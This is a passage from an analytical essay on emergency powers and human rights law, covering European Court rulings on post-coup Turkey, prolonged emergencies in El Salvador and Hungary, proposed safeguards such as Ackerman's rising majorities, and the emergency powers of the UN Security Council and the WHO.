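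In *Pişkin* the Court was prepared to accept a quick procedure for dismissing people who had clearly taken part in the coup. The dismissed man could go to the domestic courts, and the decree did not limit what they could examine, but they failed to examine his arguments in any depth. Drawing on a case about United Nations sanctions, the Court held that an emergency decree that does not expressly exclude judicial review must be read as allowing it.

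Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in Kayseri. The police identified him as a user of ByLock, an encrypted messaging application that Turkish courts considered exclusive to Gülen's followers. Intelligence officers had obtained data from ByLock's server in Lithuania. Yalçınkaya said he had never heard of the application. The courts did not let his lawyers examine the raw data and did not explain why. They treated use of ByLock as almost automatic proof that he belonged to an armed terrorist organisation, although that offence requires intent. They also cited his membership of a trade union and an association, both legal when he joined.

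The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the rule against punishment without law by 11 votes to 6, and of the right to a fair trial by 16 votes to 1, according to its *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). States cannot derogate from the first, so the emergency was no defence. The European Convention does allow them to derogate from the right to a fair trial, but the coup did not make it necessary to withhold the data without adequate safeguards.

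In May 2026 the Court extended this reasoning to a man whose conviction did not depend on the application. Şaban Yasak had worked as a volunteer mentor and supervisor in Gülen's education network and was sentenced to seven and a half years. In *Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 7 because the Turkish courts had not established that he knew the movement had become what the state called a terrorist organisation. The ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) reports that the vote was again 11 to 6 and that the judgment reversed a 2024 ruling by a smaller panel.

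### The delay, and what Turkey carried out

Mehmet Hasan Altan's judgment is the only one in the table that came while the emergency was in force. An appeal court released him three months later, in June 2018. The European Court ruled on the dismissal in *Pişkin* more than two years after the emergency ended, when the presidential system was already in place.

Some of this delay is built into the system, because applicants must normally try the national courts first. Yalçınkaya applied to the European Court in March 2020, three and a half years after his arrest, and the Court took another three and a half years to decide. In June 2017 it had turned away a teacher dismissed by decree, because Turkey had recently created a commission to review dismissals and he had not yet used it. Thousands of others had to take the same route. Giving the state a chance to correct its own mistakes is reasonable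 in normal times, but in Turkey it helped to postpone any outside ruling on the dismissals until the emergency had ended.

The Human Rights Committee was quicker in one case, but still took nearly two years. In March 2019 it found that Turkey had arbitrarily detained two men whom Malaysia had deported there in May 2017, despite Turkey's derogation from the Covenant.

The European Court's judgments are binding, unlike the Committee's views, but Kavala is still in prison. In April 2022, almost four years after the emergency ended, an Istanbul court convicted him over the Gezi Park protests of 2013, which took place three years before the emergency began. It sentenced him to life in prison without parole. In July 2022 the European Court ruled that Turkey had failed to obey its 2019 judgment. On 25 August 2026, by 15 votes to 2, it ordered his release at the earliest possible date and declared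 that his conviction must count as null and void under the Convention (European Court of Human Rights, 2026).

The Istanbul court refused to release or retry Kavala that October. According to Bianet's *Mahkeme bir kez daha AİHM’nin Osman Kavala kararını tanımadı* (2026), the court reasoned that he had not exhausted his remedies in Turkey, and that a foreign court that ruled before he did so was interfering with a sovereign state. The European Court had already rejected this objection, holding that Kavala did not have to wait for Turkey's Constitutional Court because it had taken too long over his complaints. In December his lawyers filed a complaint about the judges and asked the justice ministry to intervene, according to Bianet's *Osman Kavala’nın avukatlarından HSK'ya suç duyurusu, Bakanlığa başvuru* (2026).

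The Committee of Ministers deplored Kavala's detention in September 2026 and decided to consider further action no later than December, according to the Council of Europe's *Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)* (2026). The Committee's strongest sanctions are to suspend Turkey from the Council of Europe or expel it. If Turkey were expelled, everyone in the country would eventually lose the right to apply to the European Court.

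Compliance with *Yalçınkaya* has been poor too. Euronews (2023) reported that Turkey's justice minister called it unacceptable for the European Court to re-examine evidence that Turkish courts had found sufficient. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again in September 2024. About 8,500 similar applications were pending when he won, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). The Court applied the ruling to 239 applicants in 2025 and found against Turkey in 893 more cases in 2026, according to *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws*, a report by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, which campaigns on rights abuses in Turkey.

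### Whether the Court defers too much

Wallace thinks the European Court's restraint has let states make emergencies normal. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wallace, 2020) compiles data on all 45 derogations notified up to September 2020. They lasted 1,437 days on average, about four years, and the longest, over Northern Ireland, lasted 11,025 days. A few very long derogations raise that average, and one by Georgia in 2007 lasted only ten days. But the Court has tolerated the long ones, which matter most to the people living under them.

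The Turkish cases partly support this criticism. In the case of Kavala, whom the police arrested 15 months after the coup attempt, the Court repeated its finding that there was an emergency. Danger can continue after a coup fails, but a government should have to show that the danger still exists. Because the Court ruled on individual measures, it could condemn Kavala's detention without deciding how long Turkey was entitled to keep the emergency in force.

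Wallace also accuses the Court of overlooking defective notices. Britain applied detention powers in the Isle of Man in December 1990 but did not register the derogation until November 1998, and it faced no consequence. In Buganda, Mauritius and Aden, it notified emergencies that were already over. Wallace's example of Malaya and Singapore is weaker than it looks. Britain took almost six years to notify its emergency there, but the Convention entered into force only in September 1953, so less than nine months of that delay can count against Britain.

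Wallace argues for closer supervision by citing brutal interrogation methods, later known as the "five techniques", which British forces used in several colonies where Britain had derogated. These examples do not show that derogating made the abuse more likely, because they are not compared with conflicts in which there was no derogation.

Wallace proposes amending Article 15 through a protocol, an additional treaty. Emergency measures would have to expire after a set time. Each state would need an independent body, such as a parliamentary committee or a special reviewer, to examine both the threat and the response. A state's notice of derogation would have to name the suspended articles and describe the measures, and sending it late would itself breach the Convention. The Court would mainly check that the national review existed and worked. Wallace prefers this to an older proposal that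 states ask the Court for an advisory opinion before acting, partly because a measure that seems harmless beforehand may prove harsh in practice, and the Court's earlier approval could then count against its victims.

The rules on notices would place little burden on an honest government. The plan for national review is less convincing, because it would work best in the countries that need it least. Britain, for example, already has an independent reviewer of terrorism law. Turkey had a Constitutional Court that declined to review the decrees and a commission that the government had created by decree. The reform would help in Turkey only if the European Court examined what the reviewers had actually done, and not only the procedure, as it did in *Pişkin*.

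There is a case for deference, however. In July 2016, judges in Strasbourg would have had little basis for deciding that the danger from the army had passed, so the margin of appreciation made sense. The Court also depends on governments to obey it, and a ruling that denied the emergency after soldiers had bombed parliament would have looked absurd in Turkey and made its later judgments easier to dismiss. Accepting the emergency let the Court concentrate on the evidence against particular people, which it was well able to assess.

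Some critics think the Court now defers too little. Saadet Yüksel, the Turkish judge in *Yalçınkaya*, objected to how the majority treated Turkey's derogation, according to the commentary *Yalçınkaya v Türkiye*. Her objection is hard to sustain for the ban on punishment without law, which no derogation can suspend. It is stronger for the right to a fair trial, since Turkey was prosecuting thousands of people after an armed attack on the state. But the Turkish courts could have explained why they were withholding the data, or ordered an independent examination of it, without endangering anyone.

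Deference to the government is easiest to justify at the start of an emergency, when judges know least and a mistake could be most dangerous. It is much harder to justify a year later, especially for measures that do not need to be quick, such as criminal convictions.

### Whether law can restrain emergency power

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that legal rules assume a normal situation, and that no constitution can describe every extreme danger in advance or list everything that may be needed to overcome it. Someone must therefore decide whether the normal situation has ended and what to do about it, and no rule can dictate that decision. In Schmitt's view, whoever makes it is the real sovereign, whatever the constitution provides. Schmitt represented the national government in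 court after it took over Prussia in 1932, and he joined the Nazi party the following year.

Schmitt was right that the rules leave room for judgement. Someone must first decide whether a riot is "threatening the life of the nation", but others may still review that decision. When President Yoon declared martial law, South Korea's National Assembly overruled him within hours. Schmitt could reply that the Assembly, or the soldiers who held back, turned out to be sovereign that night. But if the sovereign is whoever prevails, nobody can use his theory to predict whether legal limits will hold.

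The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept that courts can review emergency measures but think they should usually defer to the government. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that there is a trade-off between liberty and security, and that in an emergency the right balance shifts towards security. In their view, the executive has better information than judges and can act quickly and in secret, while judges in an emergency know less than usual about the danger and do more harm when they delay action. They do not think that panic makes governments systematically worse at striking the balance. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion restrain a president more effectively than legal rules do.

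This argument fits the first days after a coup, but it doesn't justify deference in a criminal trial months later, when speed matters less and the defence wants to test the evidence. It also relies on political checks that emergency powers can disable. Indira Gandhi postponed an election while her opponents were in jail, and Turks voted on their constitution during a state of emergency. Even where elections are free, voters may not protect an unpopular minority.

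Posner and Vermeule can answer that judges don't help much in those situations either. India's Supreme Court sided with the government in 1976, and rulings by the European Court of Human Rights did not free Kavala. These cases are serious evidence that courts are weak, but they don't give judges a reason to approve measures they believe are unlawful. If political checks matter most, a ruling that the government has broken the law also gives voters and opposition parties useful information.

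Oren Gross, a legal scholar, fears that judges will damage the law if they stretch a rule to permit an exceptional measure in an emergency, because the stretched rule will remain after the crisis. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross proposed that officials who believe a catastrophe leaves them no choice should be able to act outside the law, provided they do so openly. The public could then approve what they had done, for example through a pardon or a law protecting them from liability, or let them face punishment. Because officials could not know the outcome in advance, they would have a reason not to break the law unless the need was overwhelming.

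His concern about stretched rules is well founded. The Turkish courts' reading of "caught in the act" is an example, although those courts showed little reluctance. The condition of openness is the difficulty, because officials who abuse emergency powers generally insist that they are obeying the law. Yoon tried to protect himself by falsifying the proclamation document, and Turkey's government has defended its convictions as ordinary criminal justice. The public also has to be free to refuse approval. Indian voters could punish Gandhi in 1977 only because she held an election. A majority might also approve the torture of an unpopular group, which no treaty permits even in an emergency.

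The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus defends the opposite view in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He argues that a government has no authority outside the law, so it has to justify even emergency measures by legal principles such as fairness and access to a court. Legislators and officials share this duty with judges, and they can design new institutions when ordinary courts are unsuitable, such as a tribunal that can examine secret evidence. Dyzenhaus distinguishes a "black hole", in which the law gives a prisoner no protection, from a "grey hole", in which a procedure exists but protects almost nobody. He considers the grey hole worse because it makes arbitrary power look lawful.

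*Pişkin* comes close to a grey hole, because the dismissed man could sue but the judges did not really examine his case. The European Court's response was also close to what Dyzenhaus recommends. It read the decree as preserving full review, then asked whether the courts had provided it. Vermeule objects that grey holes are unavoidable, because judges need flexible standards and will apply them more gently in a crisis. That may be true of how closely judges examine a minister's prediction about a future attack, but it does not excuse a court that fails to address a dismissed employee's arguments.

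Of the four positions, Dyzenhaus's best fits the Strasbourg judgments on Turkey. The judges did not need special knowledge of the coup to see that a man had been convicted without proof of intent. His account is weaker on what happens when officials refuse to comply, because legal reasoning alone cannot make them release a prisoner. In South Korea, enough legislators, soldiers and judges acted on the constitution to keep it in force. In Turkey, the government purged the judiciary in the first months of the emergency, so the courts that later had to carry out Strasbourg's judgments had already lost many of their independent members.

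## Ending the emergency

A government that has derogated must eventually return to normal. In General Comment 29, the Human Rights Committee holds that derogating measures must be "of an exceptional and temporary nature" and the state's main aim must be to restore full respect for the Covenant. But neither the Covenant nor the European Convention sets a maximum length for a derogation, so a government can continue one for years while claiming to pursue that aim.

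The European Court of Human Rights has not set a maximum length for an emergency either. Its guide describes *Marshall v. the United Kingdom* (2001), in which the applicant pointed out that the Human Rights Committee had called the emergency provisions in Northern Ireland excessive and had wanted Britain to consider withdrawing its derogation. The judges saw nothing in those remarks to suggest that Britain was breaking the Covenant by keeping the derogation after 1995.

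The European Court of Human Rights demands more of a government as the danger recedes, as it did in *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), the case of a Turkish judge held for about 14 months without a hearing. According to the case summary, the Court noted that, a few days after the emergency ended, Turkey began to require a hearing every 90 days in terrorism cases. Turkish courts could probably have held such hearings a year earlier.

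This approach can free a prisoner, but it leaves the emergency in place. *Prolonged emergency and derogation of human rights*, an article on Turkey, France and Ukraine, argues that the Court should abandon its earlier case law and apply the conditions of Article 15 more strictly. The Court could require a government to prove again after a year that the emergency exists, with better evidence than it needed in the first week. A fixed time limit in the treaty would be a mistake, since a war can outlast any period the drafters choose.

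### El Salvador, 2022 to 2026

Gangs killed more than 80 people in El Salvador within a few days in March 2022. On 27 March the Legislative Assembly approved a state of emergency at the request of President Nayib Bukele. The constitution limits such a suspension of rights to 30 days but allows an extension of the same length if the circumstances that caused it continue. The Assembly has extended the emergency every month since, each time deciding that those circumstances continued. It approved the 57th extension on 24 November 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026).

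El Salvador's emergency suspends the right to a defence on arrest, the privacy of correspondence, and the usual 72-hour limit on police detention, so officers can hold a suspect for 15 days before involving a judge. They had detained at least 93,162 people, about one in 65 Salvadorans, by September 2026, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Human rights organisations had recorded more than 6,400 complaints of abuse and 570 deaths in custody, most reportedly with signs of violence.

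The government's case rests on the fall in killings. It counted 1,147 homicides in 2021, 495 in 2022 and 114 in 2024. News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026) reports an official count of 1,351 days without a homicide under Bukele by October 2026, about half his time in office. The official totals leave out some deaths, including those in custody, and homicides had already fallen from more than 6,600 in 2015. Even so, the improvement since 2022 is too large to dismiss, and the mass arrests of gang members probably caused much of it.

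It is disputed whether the gangs alone were responsible for the danger in March 2022. The Salvadoran newspaper *El Faro* reported, citing recordings, that the killings followed the collapse of a secret pact between the gangs and the government. The government has denied negotiating with the gangs.

The fall in killings is a better argument for the first months of the emergency than for its fifth year. In September 2026 the Assembly justified the 55th extension by citing drug trafficking and attempts to recruit young people into gangs. Most countries prosecute these serious crimes under ordinary law. News Millenium reported that the next extension aimed to preserve the results already achieved. By that reasoning no emergency would ever end, and the Greek officers defended theirs in the same way after 1967.

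Many Salvadorans would rather keep the emergency. Bukele won about 85 per cent of the vote in February 2024, and La Prensa attributes his re-election partly to the emergency. His popularity is good reason to take the security gains seriously, but it cannot show that the measures are strictly necessary. The detainees have the most reason to object, and a majority can be content with a policy that harms other people.

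Bukele was already dominant before the emergency. His party had replaced the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber in May 2021, ten months before the killings, and the new judges allowed him to seek a second consecutive term despite the constitution's ban. The crackdown then helped his party and its allies win 57 of the Assembly's 60 seats. In July 2025 those 57 deputies voted to let a president stand for re-election indefinitely and to lengthen the term from five years to six. They had already made the constitution easier to amend, so the changes did not need approval from a second, newly elected Assembly. La Prensa cites various analysts who say the government has also used the emergency to try to silence its critics.

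United Nations experts warned in May 2023 that El Salvador's prolonged emergency was undermining the right to a fair trial. In 2024 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors the American Convention, called on the country to restore the suspended rights. Amnesty International has warned that the state may be committing crimes against humanity. The monthly votes to extend the emergency have continued despite these warnings. Because each decree has an end date, an observer looking only for open-ended measures would miss this emergency.

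### Hungary, 2015 to 2026

Hungary's emergencies overlapped. In September 2015, as large numbers of refugees crossed the country, Viktor Orbán's government declared a "crisis situation caused by mass immigration" in its southern border counties. The government extended it to the whole country in March 2016, and the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* dates the present migration emergency from 10 March of that year.

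A second, much broader emergency, called a state of danger, began on 11 March 2020 over the coronavirus, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect*. It let the government override acts of parliament by decree. Apart from a break of a few months, Hungary remained under a state of danger for six years. As the pandemic eased, Orbán's majority amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, and on 25 May 2022 the government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine.

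The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, counted the resulting decrees:

| Year | Emergency decrees | Share of all government decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 257 | 35% |
| 2021 | 286 | 34% |
| 2022 | 267 | 42% |
| 2023 | 203 | 30% |
| 2024 | 96 | 19% |

Many of the decrees had little to do with a virus or a war. One from January 2022 lifted tax secrecy so that officials could write to people receiving an unusually generous refund, and a letter signed by Orbán went out a week before the election campaign began. A decree the next month made an effective teachers' strike practically impossible. According to the European Commission, later decrees stopped banks from removing cash machines and gave the justice minister full access to a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre. András Kristóf Kádár, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, told Telex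 that the government adjusted the supposed danger of war to its political interests (*Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May*, 2025).

A decree of 3 February 2026 went further and ended court cases that municipalities, including opposition-led Budapest, had brought over a tax they had to pay to the state. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) called this a severe blow to the rule of law. The Constitutional Court annulled the relevant provisions on 6 May, but by then Orbán had lost the April election.

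That court had previously done little to control the decrees. The European Commission found that the court considered 24 cases about emergency measures in 2025 without ruling on the substance of any. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped 15 because the government had already repealed the rules being challenged. A government can therefore use a decree while it is useful and withdraw it before a judge examines it.

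Renewal votes did not restrain Orbán either. A government could declare a state of danger for 30 days and then needed a two-thirds vote in parliament for each extension of up to six months. His coalition had won 135 of the 199 seats in 2022, two more than it needed. From January 2026 the government also needed a two-thirds vote to override acts of parliament. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee considered this safeguard largely illusory while one side held such a majority (*Same Old, Same Old*, 2026). Gárdos-Orosz and Burján (2025) describe how repeated declarations made an exceptional measure normal.

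The last extension kept the state of danger in force through the April 2026 election, which Orbán lost despite the advantages the emergency powers gave him. The new government, led by Péter Magyar of the Tisza party, let the state of danger expire on 13 May 2026, a date the European Commission confirms. It ended because voters had chosen a government that did not want to renew it. That government could probably have won the two-thirds vote needed for another extension, since parliament passed a constitutional amendment in July, which requires the same majority.

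Some of its effects remain because Orbán's majority passed acts in 2025 and 2026 that turned most of the emergency decrees into ordinary statutes, which did not depend on the state of danger. France did something similar in 2017, when it put versions of several emergency powers into permanent law before ending a two-year emergency over terrorism.

Magyar's government also extended the older migration emergency, which was due to end on 7 September 2026, to 31 December. Police can continue to send people to Serbia without examining their cases individually if they have entered or stayed in Hungary illegally. Pester Lloyd's *UNHCR kritisiert Ungarns Verlängerung des Notstands* (2026) reported this and the UN refugee agency's criticism of the extension. Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify the emergency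 no longer existed.

According to infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026), Magyar mainly cited a crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, where tens of thousands of people had tried to cross the border in a single day after a Spanish court ruling. He argued that smugglers would exploit even a small change in the law. This may justify preparing for a crisis, but it does not show that Hungary was in one. Hungarian law's numerical thresholds for this emergency start at several hundred asylum seekers a day, though the law also includes a vaguer ground based on security threats. In recent years Hungary has registered only about 30 asylum applications a year, partly because it makes most people apply first at an embassy abroad.

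Magyar promised to use the remaining weeks to build a lawful system that would protect both the border and Hungarians' money. The European Union was fining Hungary €1 million a day over its asylum rules. The day before he announced the extension, Euronews' *Expiring emergency migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reported that Brussels and Budapest were exploring whether letting two temporary migration laws lapse could help end the fine. Magyar had campaigned against Orbán and had already given up much broader powers, yet he extended this emergency, probably because voters might blame him for any increase in migration after it ended.

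### Expiry dates, renewal votes and time limits

The simplest safeguard is automatic expiry, where the emergency ends on a set date unless someone renews it. It matters who can renew it. In the United States, a national emergency lasts a year and the president can renew it alone. Congress can end one against the president's wishes, but in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

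A renewal vote lets parliament decide whether an emergency should continue. It works best when members receive new evidence and have time to question it. The Salvadoran Assembly passed its 55th extension without a debate. Hungary's parliament voted less often, but its majority usually gave no adequate reasons, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. The Hungarian government can extend the country's migration emergency by decree, without a parliamentary vote, for up to six months at a time.

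A limit on total duration prevents a government from extending an emergency indefinitely. Spain's constitution allows a state of exception to last 30 days, with one extension of the same length. Such a limit suits riots better than wars. It is also easy to avoid if the government can declare a new emergency when the old one expires, as Hungary's did when it replaced its pandemic emergency with one based on the war in Ukraine. A constitution could prevent this by requiring an interval between emergencies, with an exception for an armed attack, but the government would then have a reason to describe the next danger as an attack.

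Emergency decrees need their own expiry rule because they can remain in force after the declaration that justified them ends. Hungary shows that cancelling decrees automatically is not enough if the same majority can first convert them into statutes. A stronger rule would forbid conversion until the emergency has ended and require the normal legislative procedure, including public consultation. It would be better still to allow conversion only after the next election. A useful health measure might then lapse for a while, but that seems acceptable.

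### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed a more ambitious safeguard in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months, but each further extension would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. Ackerman reasoned that a real emergency should keep its support across parties, while a doubtful one would lose it. Once the threshold reached 80 per cent, just over a fifth of the legislators could restore normal law by voting against an extension.

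Applied to the two parliaments, the rule gives opposite results:

| Stage | Majority required | El Salvador: 57 of 60 votes available | Hungary under Orbán: 135 of 199 votes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | More than 50% | 31 needed: passes | 100 needed: passes |
| Next two months | 60% | 36 needed: passes | 120 needed: passes |
| Next two months | 70% | 42 needed: passes | 140 needed: fails |
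| Every two months after that | 80% | 48 needed: passes | 160 needed: fails |

Under Ackerman's rising vote thresholds, Orbán would have needed opposition votes within months in Hungary. In El Salvador, even the highest threshold would not have blocked the extension of September 2026, which La Prensa confirms was backed by 57 of the 60 deputies, or 95 per cent. The Salvadoran constitution already requires three-quarters of the deputies to suspend the right to a defence and the limit on police detention, which is close to Ackerman's final stage. A threshold of 58 votes would have blocked the extension, but it would also let three deputies end the country's response to an invasion.

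The rule might have worked in El Salvador earlier. In March 2022, 67 of the Assembly's 84 deputies voted for the emergency, one short of 80 per cent. If support had stayed at that level and the government had not won over one more deputy, Ackerman's last step would have ended the emergency that autumn. The next year, while the emergency was in force, the Assembly cut its own size to 60 and changed how it allocated seats. Bukele's party then won 54 of the 60 seats with about 70 per cent of the vote, which shows that the reliability of a threshold measured in seats depends on the electoral rules.

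High thresholds can also end emergency powers while the emergency continues. In July 2025, while Russia was still attacking Ukraine, about 320 members of its parliament voted to extend martial law. That was about 71 per cent of the 450 seats, too few to pass Ackerman's last step. Many seats were vacant, some because Russia occupied the districts, and the share of sitting members was closer to 80 per cent. Anyone adopting the rule would have to count only members able to take their seats, and prevent a government from creating vacancies by arresting its opponents.

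South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A declaration lasts 21 days, a simple majority can extend it for up to three months, and later extensions need 60 per cent. In 2020 the government responded to the coronavirus under disaster legislation instead of declaring a state of emergency. A minister extended the state of disaster monthly for two years without needing a vote in parliament. This was not simply a way to avoid the constitutional limits, since disaster law did not allow the government to derogate from constitutional rights. But it shows how strict rules on one kind of emergency power can make another kind more attractive.

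Rising majorities therefore help most against a government like Orbán's, which has a large majority but faces a substantial opposition. They work only if opposition members won their seats in a fair election and can vote without fear of arrest, and if the constitution is harder to amend than the rule is to satisfy. Orbán's two-thirds majority was enough to amend Hungary's constitution, so he could have abolished an 80 per cent requirement before it took effect. The safeguard has to be in place before one party is strong enough to remove it. It also needs a court willing to declare the emergency over when the votes fall short.

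## When an international organisation holds emergency powers

The conditions on derogation bind states that have joined a human rights treaty. Only states can join the Covenant, so when the United Nations or the World Health Organization (WHO) acts in a crisis, Article 4 does not require it to give notice of a derogation or show that its measures are strictly necessary. A global AI emergency authority would be in the same position unless its founders wrote such duties into its charter.

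Human rights law still applies to the governments that carry out an organisation's decisions. In 2008 the Human Rights Committee found that Belgium had violated the Covenant by submitting the names of a married couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, for a United Nations terrorism blacklist although no court had convicted them. But Belgium could not remove them from the list by itself. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's duties under the Charter priority over its duties under other treaties, so a government can often argue that the Charter required it to act.

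Most national constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and what powers follow. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that international organisations usually have no such rules, because their founders did not expect them to become powerful enough to need any. Instead, an organisation makes what he calls an "authority leap", abruptly expanding its powers and justifying this by necessity, usually while denying that it is doing anything legally exceptional.

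Chapter VII of the UN Charter is the closest thing to an emergency constitution. It lets the Security Council decide that there is a threat to the peace and respond with sanctions or military force. The Council's decisions bind every member state. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The WHO has had written emergency rules since 2005, but they allow it only to recommend measures.

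| | State derogating under the Covenant | Security Council under Chapter VII | WHO under its 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The government | The Council | The Director-General, after hearing expert advisers |
| **Test** | Threat to the life of the nation | Threat to the peace, which the Charter does not define | Extraordinary event that may spread disease between countries and need a joint response |
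| **Limits** | Strict necessity; non-derogable rights | No list of protected rights | Advice only; must consider less restrictive options |
| **Time limit** | None fixed | None unless the resolution sets one | Three months, renewable |
| **Review** | National courts and treaty bodies | No court can annul a resolution | Expert committee with no power to overrule |

### The Security Council as a legislator

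On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council adopted Resolution 1373 without public debate. It ordered all states to make supporting or financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets, tighten their borders and share intelligence. The Council had previously used Chapter VII mainly against particular dangers, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 1373 was in effect a law for the whole world, because it treated terrorism in general as a threat to the peace, applied to every country and had no end date.

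A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. The Council took many of the new duties from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that only a minority of UN members had ratified, and imposed them on the rest. Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers, while the permanent members maintained that the Charter allowed the move. Few governments objected at the time. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes Andrés Franco, the deputy ambassador of Colombia, which then had a seat on the Council: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

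The United States had drafted most of the resolution and modelled it on its own laws, so it had to change almost nothing in those laws to comply. The resolution did not define terrorism, and the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used its provisions against the domestic opposition. An international emergency measure can therefore help entrench national rulers who had no part in adopting it.

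The Council legislated again in April 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. This time it held an open debate, in which Brazil, India, Pakistan and other developing countries objected that the Charter did not make the Council a legislator, and that it should not both write rules and enforce them. They won a few changes in wording. Brazil and Pakistan, which had seats on the Council that year, then joined the unanimous vote for the resolution. Hardly any government protested in 2014 when the Council imposed similar duties concerning people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. The Council added to those duties in 2017.

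*Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) collects short essays on such cases. In one, Monika Heupel explains how the UN Security Council made Resolution 1540 seem ordinary. The committee overseeing it worked with established arms control bodies and asked for the kind of progress reports that governments already sent to other organisations. The committee also gave potential critics reasons to cooperate. Academics could join its expert group, and the Council did not punish governments that deliberately failed to comply.

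In Kreuder-Sonnen's view, the Council has permanently acquired the power to make law. Heupel is more cautious, because governments that accept one such resolution have not necessarily accepted the practice. The record so far supports Heupel, since the Council has legislated in this way on only three subjects, all connected with terrorism. But Resolution 1373 is still in force, and the Council can use the precedent again when its permanent members next agree on a threat.

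### The terrorism blacklist and the *Kadi* judgments

The Council's other response to terrorism affected individuals directly. Since 1999 one of its committees had kept a list of people and groups connected with the Taliban, and the Council soon extended the list to al-Qaeda. After September 2001 the list grew quickly. All states had to freeze the assets of anyone on it and stop them from travelling. The committee, made up of the Council's own members, chose the names in private, using information from governments. The people listed had no hearing and could not appeal. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared their situation to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him.

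Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets to comply. He denied any link with terrorism and sued. The EU's lower court dismissed his case in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that decision in September 2008. It held that the EU's own regulation had to respect fundamental rights, even when the EU was carrying out a UN decision, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. It did not claim to review the Security Council's resolution. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons for his listing and kept his assets frozen.

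EU judges annulled the measure again in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that ruling, because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations. The UN committee had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

These judgments did not bind the Security Council, but unless the UN procedure changed, European governments would have to disobey either the Council or their own courts. Non-governmental organisations, a group of like-minded states and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly were also pressing for reform. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests from people on the list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the person and reports to the committee.

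Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Before then, a single member could keep someone on the list indefinitely.

The reform still leaves much unreviewed. The Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough reason to keep a person listed today, not whether the original listing was justified, so nobody receives compensation for a mistake. Governments can withhold secret evidence. The Ombudsperson's full reports are confidential, and the Council can overrule the recommendations. The post was also vacant for nearly a year from August 2017.

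The largest gap is that the Ombudsperson's mandate covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. People on other UN sanctions lists can apply to an office called the Focal Point, which passes their requests to the relevant committee but cannot recommend their removal. The Council therefore gave up some discretion over one list but kept the power to blacklist people without a trial.

### SARS and the rules of 2005

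In 2002 the WHO had very little authority over epidemics. Its International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and it could not publish information about an outbreak in a country without that country's approval. Governments often preferred to stay silent because news of an epidemic reduces tourism and trade.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a previously unknown pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO heard about it from other sources and issued a global alert in March 2003. In April, without consulting the governments affected, it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong. It later extended the warnings to ten areas, including Toronto, and publicly criticised China for withholding information.

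Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, point out that the WHO had never received a mandate for the travel warnings it issued during the 2003 SARS outbreak. Some lawyers think the broad aims in its constitution may have justified them. The affected governments protested but also worked to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings. The outbreak ended within months, after 8,096 known infections and 774 deaths.

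Most governments considered this a success, and it ended a stalemate over new health regulations, which they had been discussing since the mid-1990s. In 2005 they adopted a revision that gave the WHO legal authority for much of what it had done during SARS. The revision entered into force in 2007.

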